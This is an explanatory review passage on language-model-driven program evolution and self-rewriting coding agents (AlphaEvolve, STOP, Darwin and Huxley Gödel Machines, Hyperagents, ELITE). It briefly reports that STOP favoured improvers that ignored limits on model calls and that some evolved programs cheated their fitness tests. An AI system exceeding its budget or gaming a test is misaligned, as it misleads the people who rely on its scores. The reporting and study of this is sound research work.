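In 2022, Metz and colleagues published VeLO, a larger learned optimizer that took about 4,000 chip-months to train on Google's specialised chips. It worked on many tasks without adjustment but did less well on models much larger than those it was trained on. In a 2023 evaluation, Fady Rezk and colleagues found that it was not reliably better or faster than hand-written optimizers. Developers of large language models have mostly kept using hand-written optimizers such as AdamW.

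## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Lenat had to redesign EURISKO's heuristics before the program could edit them usefully. A language model can edit ordinary code in almost any field because it learned from a vast amount of code that people wrote and revised. This makes useful mutations much more common, but it also makes selection's contribution harder to measure, since a good enough model might write the final program without selection.

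### Learning to mutate from human edits

Programmers who share code on sites such as GitHub record each change as the lines removed, the lines added and a short message about its purpose. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a model trained on these records to predict the change a person made, given the original file and the message. To mutate a program, they gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", then applied the change it predicted.

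People mostly edit code to repair or improve it, so a model that imitates their edits proposes changes that usually keep a program working and sometimes make it better. These mutations are directed, even if the model has no information about the fitness test.

Lehman and colleagues compared the model with random mutation on a short function that adds four binary digits and returns whether the total is odd. They put up to five bugs into it. The first four each gave a variable the wrong name, and the fifth made the function take the remainder after dividing by 3 instead of 2. A single mutation had to fix all the bugs. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. The model's success rate dropped only when the fifth bug was added, and it could still fix all five.

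Random repairs are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If a random edit has a 1 in 20 chance of making any one repair, it has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of making all five. The model's repairs are correlated, because the rest of the function shows what the variables should be called. The fifth bug was a different kind of mistake, so the model had to find that repair separately. The test favours the model because it gives no credit for repairing only some of the bugs, and directed mutation saves the most attempts when several changes must be made together. But real programs often need several matching changes at once, and this model, with 300 million weights, was tiny by the standards of 2026.

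In the main experiment, the model wrote programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs for a simulator called Sodarace, which was not in its training data. Starting from simple hand-written examples, the model made edits that still ran, and selection kept the designs that walked. This loop produced hundreds of thousands of working programs.

A model that can write code may not be able to improve it. *Satori-SWE* reports that models trained in the ordinary way to write fixes from a description of the bug and the surrounding code struggle to refine an existing fix.

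### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used this kind of loop to find new mathematical constructions. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, drew millions of proposals from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands of proposals to evolve programs of up to hundreds of lines. Because it tests fewer programs, each test can be much more demanding and use up to about 100 hours of computing.

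A user supplies a fitness test, a complete but possibly crude starting program with markers around the parts that may change, and any useful background. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

1. It draws a parent from its archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with an edit, written as passages of existing code and their replacements.
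4. The system makes the replacements and runs the new program.
5. The fitness test scores it.
6. The program goes into the archive with its score.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images. The prompt contains an earlier version of the program, which reached 79.6% accuracy, and the current one, which reached 86.2%. The model's reply includes a reason for the edit, which is that the network is too small. The edit adds more layers and replaces the training procedure Adam with AdamW, and a test then determines whether these changes help. Any programmer in the field would think of both changes, but a random edit would be very unlikely to make either one correctly.

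The archive, or program database, draws on two older methods for preserving variety. Island models divide a population into groups that evolve mostly separately, so an early success in one can't take over the rest. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of such features. When programs are sorted by length, a long one can survive even if a short one scores better.

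AlphaEvolve uses two models to propose programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of the proposals, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally generates a better one. The best mix presumably depends on the test, since weak proposals waste more time when the test is slow. AlphaEvolve can also try new programs on easy cases first and drop the poor ones before the full test.

### What AlphaEvolve found

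Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that needed fewer, worked for ordinary numbers, and let a program multiply larger matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, which uses complex numbers. That saves about 2% of the multiplications each time a program divides a matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known result for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

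AlphaEvolve did so indirectly, by evolving a program that used gradient descent to find multiplication methods. Across 15 mutations, it changed the program's starting values, its formula for error and its procedure for adjusting numbers. The fitness test measured the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it got there from random starts. A mutation could therefore score higher by making the search more reliable, even before the search set a record.

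Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some gains were very small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touched a central one. The previous record was 592.

Google also used an early version of AlphaEvolve to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is half idle. AlphaEvolve used a simulator and records of past workloads to evolve a formula for ranking machines when a new job arrives. The formula is only a few lines long, and it did better than the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced it across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

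### How much did the loop gain?

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, and one of its results sped up the training of their successors. Training Gemini depends on kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one computationally heavy operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve improved the rules that an important kernel uses to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

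These figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of training time. A program that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Further work on the kernel could not have cut training time by more than about 5% in total.

The effect on later improvement was much smaller still. Even if a model's skill at finding speed-ups grew in proportion to the computation used to train it, training that runs 1% faster would give a model only 1% better at finding the next speed-up, so that speed-up would be 1.01% instead of 1%. No experiment could detect that difference. This feedback would matter only after dozens of rounds. If new targets never ran out, training speed would double in 51 rounds with the feedback and 70 without it.

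The calculation leaves out engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues say that work on the kernel fell from several months to days. That may have sped up Google's research more than the 1% cut in training time did, but they don't estimate by how much. People also still had to choose the kernel, write the test, install the result and train the next model.

### Later uses and open successors

In 2026 Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available to its customers, after trials in fields such as logistics, chip design and genomics. AlphaEvolve still needs a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

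Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other developers have built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models whose weights anyone can download. It also beats OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget. These open systems let outsiders test what each part of the loop contributes.

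### Does the model do all the work?

Asking a model for a complete program many times and keeping the best one might work as well as evolution. This still uses the fitness test to pick the winner, but no program builds on another. If repeated sampling matches evolution with the same amount of compute, selecting programs to build on adds little.

Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same starting program every time. With the same computing budget, it did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the sphere problem, as did versions with no background information in the prompt. Using only a small model or allowing changes to just one function also worsened the results on matrix multiplication. These results are evidence that selection helps, but they are reported only as curves, averaged over three runs, for two tasks on which AlphaEvolve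 had already done well.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got a different result with ShinkaEvolve. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A second method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may explain some of this. On the sphere problem, no method got beyond 438, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

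How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. On one of the nine problems, an inequality from Fourier analysis, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its published result for packing circles in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it. Gideoni and colleagues draw the same conclusion from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Telling the system about a relevant theorem there could decide whether it found an improvement or got stuck.

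### Comparing at equal cost

A fair comparison between evolutionary search and independent sampling should give each method the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. An evolutionary prompt uses many tokens because it contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons that allow each method the same number of proposals therefore give evolution about six times as many tokens.

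Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, running each system 40 times on each task with 200 proposals per run. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples per task. They corrected for programs that had cheated the test. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score at equal token use, so 1.27 means that evolution's best score was 27% higher.

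| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 cases. Matching the two methods by tokens instead of by number of proposals explains little of this. It gave the sampler about six times as many attempts, but only reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7%. Sampling had nearly stopped improving, and the last doubling of the number of samples raised its scores by between 0% and 3.6%. The evolutionary runs were still improving, so a longer comparison would probably have favoured them more.

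The advantage also depends on the model. The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by an average of 30% on the three practical tasks, and by more than 50% on data transfers. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, and it is hard to predict how a stronger one would change the gap. It could solve more of these tasks in one attempt, but people could also give it harder ones.

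A calculation shows why the task matters. Suppose a good program needs several improvements, and the model gets each one right half the time. An independent sample must contain all of them at once, while a selection loop can find them one by one but uses six times as much compute per attempt. The table gives the average compute needed, counting one independent sample as 1.

| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Selection loop |
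|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 36 |
| 6 | 64 | 72 |
| 9 | 512 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 240 |

Sampling takes less compute for short chains of improvements, and selection takes far less for long ones if the test gives partial credit. This fits the results, since Oved and colleagues say that the Heilbronn problem has a long path of improvement on which editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

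Other tests have had similar results. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and allowed each method 64 proposals. Evolution kept producing better programs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. But the comparison counted proposals rather than tokens, which favours evolution.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) keeps no archive and repeatedly asks the model to edit the best program so far. It reports better results than both repeated sampling and more elaborate evolutionary systems. It also argues that the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field. Hill Sampling is still selection, and closely resembles the one-parent loop for the 20 yes-or-no choices, with a language model in place of random flips.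 Its success suggests that complicated archives may be unnecessary on these tasks, but that building on the best earlier program is worthwhile.

### What the mutations change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems and traced the best program in each run back to its starting point. The typical chain had six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the search budget went to proposals that did not lead to the best program. These short chains help explain why independent sampling can compete with evolutionary search.

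The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that added an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a conventional optimisation method, using only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full evolutionary run. For these problems, the language model was most useful early on, when it changed the program's structure. The conventional method could have done much of the later work.

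About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during almost every run. The prompt usually includes some earlier programs but not a full history of what the lineage has tried and dropped, so even a model that is very good at programming can repeat discarded work.

Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave a model the prompt from each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the prompt, which included selected earlier programs, and the rest came from chance in the model's sampling.

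### Evolving the search strategy

In most of these systems the search strategy is fixed, and only the programs evolve. Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolved both the prompts that a model used to solve problems and the instructions for rewriting those prompts. AlphaEvolve has a similar option, in which the model suggests additions to its own prompts and the system evolves them in a separate archive. When Novikov and colleagues turned this option off, AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication. That comparison resembles the frozen-copy test, but the curve doesn't show whether the prompts would have kept improving.

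*EvoX* (2026) describes a system that evolves the strategy for choosing which earlier programs go into the prompt and how to present them. It runs one strategy for a set number of proposals and measures progress. If progress has stalled, a language model writes a new strategy based on how earlier ones performed. The system therefore selects among strategies as well as programs, but more slowly.

The comparison by Oved and colleagues gives an idea of how much evolving the strategy helps. At equal token cost, EvoX scored between 0% and 6% higher than OpenEvolve, which keeps its strategy fixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, EvoX scored between 1% lower and 9% higher. The two systems differ in other ways, so evolving the strategy may not account for all of these small gains. A stricter test would compare EvoX with a copy that never changes its strategy.

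Rankings also change with the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaEvolve was 3% ahead of EvoX on the Heilbronn problem after a single run, but EvoX was slightly ahead when each system kept the best of 40 runs. Another 2026 comparison, which Oved and colleagues cite, found that no arrangement of such systems won on every task. A strategy that evolved on one task may therefore not improve results on another.

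*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) lets a model rewrite more of the search. An inner loop changes a neural network's settings, trains the network and keeps the changes that help. An outer loop reads the inner loop's code, looks for bottlenecks and inserts new Python code while the search is running. Both loops use the same language model, so a stronger model can't explain any gain. But the outer loop uses extra computation and time, so a fair comparison would have to give the original inner loop the same amount. The outer loop does not rewrite itself, and the paper leaves that to future work.

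### Training a better proposer

The other way to improve the proposer is to train the language model on the results of its searches. Lehman and colleagues did this in 2022, training their model on the robots that evolution had produced. The trained model outperformed the original on a harder version of the robot problem, in which more of the program could change.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) does this on a larger scale for machine-learning engineering, the work of building and training predictive models. Its developers assembled 5,758 practice tasks and trained a model to draft, improve, debug and combine programs, rewarding it according to how well the programs ran. They tested it on past data-science competitions held out of training. With the same evolutionary search, the original model won medals in 39% of cases and the trained model in 61%. The original model is a frozen copy of the old proposer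 here, so the training clearly produced a better proposer for this kind of work.

The developers measured the contributions of search and training separately on a second set of tasks, which are long projects where a program can improve in many steps. The original model matched the best known result on 20% of these tasks with other agent code and on 50% with the developers' evolutionary search. Replacing the original model with the trained one then raised the share to 70%. Selection therefore contributed at least as much as the better proposer on these tasks.

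The trained model is good at the kind of work that goes into building AI models, so its gains could in principle help produce its successor. The developers call it the first generation. So far, people have designed the practice tasks, the rewards and the training procedure.

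## Can a program that rewrites itself become better at rewriting itself?

A self-rewriting agent, unlike AlphaEvolve, edits the program that does the editing. Programming is a convenient skill for this because a change that helps an agent repair other people's code may also help it repair its own. The main systems of this kind from 2023 to 2026 all kept their language models frozen and changed only the agent code, so any gain in their ability to improve themselves had to come from using the same model better.

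### STOP, an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a fitness test, asks a language model for several better versions, tests them and returns the best. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input. Its fitness is then its average result on ordinary problems:

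û(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks,

where s is a task's starting solution, u is the task's test, and I(u, s) is the solution that improver I returns. In each round, the current improver receives its own code and this test:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁).

The main task was to find a hidden rule in data with some wrong labels. Each example was a string of ten binary digits, labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions was odd. The average score on new examples of the task rose over the first few rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

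GPT-3.5 started with the higher score, 65% against 61%, so it was not worse at the task itself. Its ideas for better improvers were usually reasonable, but it often coded them badly. One kind of improver replaced strings at random in a few lines of whatever code it received. That did little harm to short solutions, but it damaged the improver's own, longer code. This resembles von Neumann's threshold, below which machines build worse machines. But three models on one task cannot show where the threshold lies or how sharp it is. Zelikman and colleagues also think that better agent code and a larger budget might get a weaker model past it.

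GPT-4 mostly turned the improver into a standard search method, such as keeping several good solutions and working on each. Zelikman and colleagues then gave one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, five problems it had not met before:

| Problem | Starting solution | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
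| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden rule, with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The original improver serves as a frozen copy here, so STOP did produce a program that was better at improving other programs. It is less clear whether that program was also better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the two skills need not go together, which is one reason individual runs did not improve in every round. STOP also kept only its latest improver, so one bad round could spoil all the later ones. When limits on calls to the model were loose, improvers that ignored them scored better, so STOP selected those improvers. A fair comparison of improvers must therefore enforce an equal budget. Zelikman and colleagues do not call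 the system full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, since a new tool may improve the model's work on one project and worsen it on another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Gödel Agent (2024) had already changed its own code while running. Ren and colleagues single out the archive as the Darwin Gödel Machine's contribution, because it lets the search follow many lineages at once.

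The archive starts with one simple coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent can run commands, and it has an editing tool that can only view or replace whole files. The system then makes 80 new agents, each in five steps:

1. It draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
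3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of drawing a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 while it is childless and 0.05 after nine children. A childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks has nearly the same weight, 0.047. The search therefore keeps returning to weak agents that it has neglected.

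Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents repair reported faults in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided selection, so some of the 38.0% came from luck or a fit to those particular tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

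A programmer might have suggested many of the edits. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage, and they began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. In the lineage of the final SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents. A loop that always edited its best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

The evolved agent code also worked with other models, though its advantage varied by benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the two agents solved 35.6% and 36.8% with the same model, so almost none of the gain carried over.

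### Freezing the improver

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a fixed editor would have found the same tools by running a version in which the original agent made every edit. The agents it produced could keep getting better, but they never edited other agents or themselves. The table compares this version with two others on the tasks that guided selection.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
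| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The frozen improver is the key comparison for recursion, while the other two versions show how much the search depends on variety. The frozen improver applies the frozen-copy test to a whole run, keeping the archive, the parent rule and the tests and changing only which agent does the editing, so the full system's lead of 10 or 11 points over it is evidence that the evolved agents had become better editors. A larger share of the full system's new agents could also still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5% under the frozen improver. The new tools may explain this, since an agent that can replace one line is less likely to break its own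 code than one that has to rewrite the whole file.

Even so, the frozen improver achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot, so about 60% of the improvement needed no recursion. The evidence that recursion produced the rest is modest, because the ten-point gap on Polyglot is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the full system's score there is fairly stable.

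The full system also cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as the frozen version, which cost about $10,000. Both made the same number of agents, but with the full system's budget the frozen version could have made about twice as many. The extra agents might not have closed the gap, since the frozen version's progress slowed early in the run while the full system kept improving. We would expect this pattern if better editors were making the difference.

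The version without an archive did worst. It had almost no selection, because each new agent replaced its parent if it could still edit code, however badly it scored. With a language model from 2024, directed mutation without selection by score gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other.

The program could also rewrite only part of the system that improved it. The model was frozen, and people had designed the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the instructions to o1.

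### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and productive lineages

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well at programming, on the assumption that they will also be good at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of score with the later success of an agent's descendants. The measures that earlier systems used to choose parents correlated with that success at only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some middling agents had descendants that kept improving. Selection for immediate results had caused a similar problem with mutation rates in Avida.

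Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its lineage, which biologists call a clade. They define its "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected score of the best agent in its lineage when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from results so far:

estimate = tests passed by the whole lineage ÷ tests taken by the whole lineage.

Suppose two agents have three children each:

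| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 24 of 60 | 54 of 110 (49%) |
| B | 22 of 50 | 42 of 60 | 64 of 110 (58%) |

A selection rule based on agents' own scores would favour A, while the lineage rule favours B. To choose a parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a plausible success rate at random for each lineage, based on its passes and failures, and picks the lineage with the highest rate. A lineage with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is still picked occasionally. The system also tests agents one task at a time, and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

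The lineage estimate correlated with long-term success on the two benchmarks at 0.78 and 0.63. With it, the system did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both and used less computing time. Wang and colleagues also prove that exact knowledge of clade-metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions in this setting. The proof does not extend to estimates, and it assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

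The lineage rule is a better way to choose parents, but it does not separate the ability to improve from the abilities a lineage inherits. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a founder that is good at programming will tend to have good children even if it is a mediocre editor. The rule can judge an agent with no children yet only by its own score. People wrote the rule, and the agents cannot change it.

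### Hyperagents and the editable meta agent

Both Gödel machines rely on the overlap between programming and self-editing. Other tasks lack this overlap. An agent that learns to write better poems has not learned to edit its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one program: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent that can edit the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, while the Darwin Gödel Machine uses long, fixed instructions. The language models stay frozen here too.

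On Polyglot this brought no advantage. The score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. Zhang and colleagues then ran hyperagents on two other jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks held back from the search.

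| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system beat the frozen meta agent on both jobs by more than chance would easily explain, which makes this a stronger result than the single comparison on SWE-bench. But the zeros for paper decisions make the progress look larger than it was. A coin flip would be right half the time, and the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so much of the rise to 0.710 may have come from fixing the format. Instructions that people had adapted to the two jobs did nearly as well as the full system, and the remaining difference could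 be chance.

### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang and colleagues also measure the meta agent's skill directly, using improvement@k (imp@k). They hold a meta agent fixed and let it make up to *k* new task agents from a starting one. They then choose the best new agent using separate validation tasks, and imp@k is its gain in test score over the starting agent. This makes it possible to run the frozen-copy test on the meta agent alone.

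They used 50 attempts and a job that the hyperagents had not worked on, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A grader scores well if it agrees with human experts. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots, and transferred one half or both:

| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
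| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both agents | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when Zhang and colleagues moved them to the same job. During their earlier runs, the hyperagents had written code to track scores and store notes. In one note, they described a version as too harsh on papers and suggested combining it with a more balanced one. They later noted that the next change had gone too far, since the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

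This is the clearest evidence that a self-rewriting program can become better at rewriting, because it compares old and new meta agents directly and in an unfamiliar field. But the gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent could raise the score a lot by fixing the format alone. When Zhang and colleagues started from a good grader built by other researchers, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

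The head start also faded. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience from other fields helped the system produce a good grader sooner, but there is little sign that it led to a better one.

Luo and colleagues say recursion requires two links. First, what a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the improver must use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. The imp@50 result supports the first link but cannot test the second, because the meta agent stays fixed while it works on task agents. A direct test of the second link would have the original and evolved meta agents each edit the same meta agent, then compare the two resulting agents by imp@50. The frozen-improver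 runs include both links but cannot separate them.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The hyperagents could not change the language model, the tests, the task data or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how parents were chosen, but a preliminary experiment let them edit that rule.

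### ELITE, self-editing without task scores

STOP, the two Gödel machines and Hyperagents all use task scores to decide what to keep or where to search next. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed those scores from the loop. Their system, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), goes through five steps in each generation, with a frozen language model doing the reasoning:

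1. It reads the current agent's code and proposes seven different improvements.
2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Automatic checks discard copies that do not load, lack a required function or change forbidden files.
4. It compares the remaining edits, looks for overlaps and conflicts, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones.
5. Stricter checks briefly run the new agent's main functions. If it fails, the old agent stays.

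No candidate attempts a benchmark task during this process. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE's performance with that of both Gödel machines afterwards. All three started from the same agent and model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Gödel machines used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, to guide their search. The table gives averages over three runs on those 60 tasks and on two other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is the version of SWE-bench that the Darwin Gödel Machine used in 2025.

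| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during search | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

ELITE came within three points of the other systems on the tasks those systems had used for selection, and did better than them on the tasks they had not used. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell slightly further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%, but again did best on the other two benchmarks.

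The Gödel machines may have adapted too closely to their 60 tasks, but an ablation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. With one proposal per generation instead of seven, ELITE reached 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro but stayed at 64.0% on each of the other benchmarks. It had never used a SWE-bench Pro task either, so it could not have adapted to them. The starting agent probably had faults that mattered mostly on SWE-bench Pro, so any system that fixed them would gain mostly there. But this was a single run, and the starting scores left room for improvement on all three benchmarks.

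ELITE still used selection, because the automatic checks decided which agents could continue. Without the checks, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's, and the scores on the other benchmarks fell by 13 and 19 points. Even a good proposer sometimes breaks the program, and later generations then inherit the damage. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven edited copies from the first successful generation of one run. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%.

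ELITE shows that an agent can edit itself usefully without task scores, but leaves open whether the edited agents became better at editing. The original agent might have done as well if it had made every edit, and none of the seven ablations that Ren and colleagues report tests this.

### Selection against directed change

ELITE's first successful generation shows that directed mutation can make selection much less important. Six of the seven changes raised the score by more than 16 points, so choosing any of those six would have worked almost as well as choosing the best. Task scores, which use most of the Gödel machines' computation, would have improved the choice only slightly. The combined agent scored 81.7%, higher than five of the seven copies but lower than the best.

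Later progress was slower. Four more successful generations raised that run's score only from 81.7% to 86.7%, and two of the four lowered it. Once the obvious faults are gone, a plausible edit is less likely to be a real improvement, so testing can filter out more bad edits. Another ablation fits this explanation. Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each generation and kept the best. The final score was 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, six points above the full version of ELITE, but 62.0% on Polyglot, seven points below. Selection by score improved performance on the benchmark used for selection and reduced it on the other, though this was also a single run.

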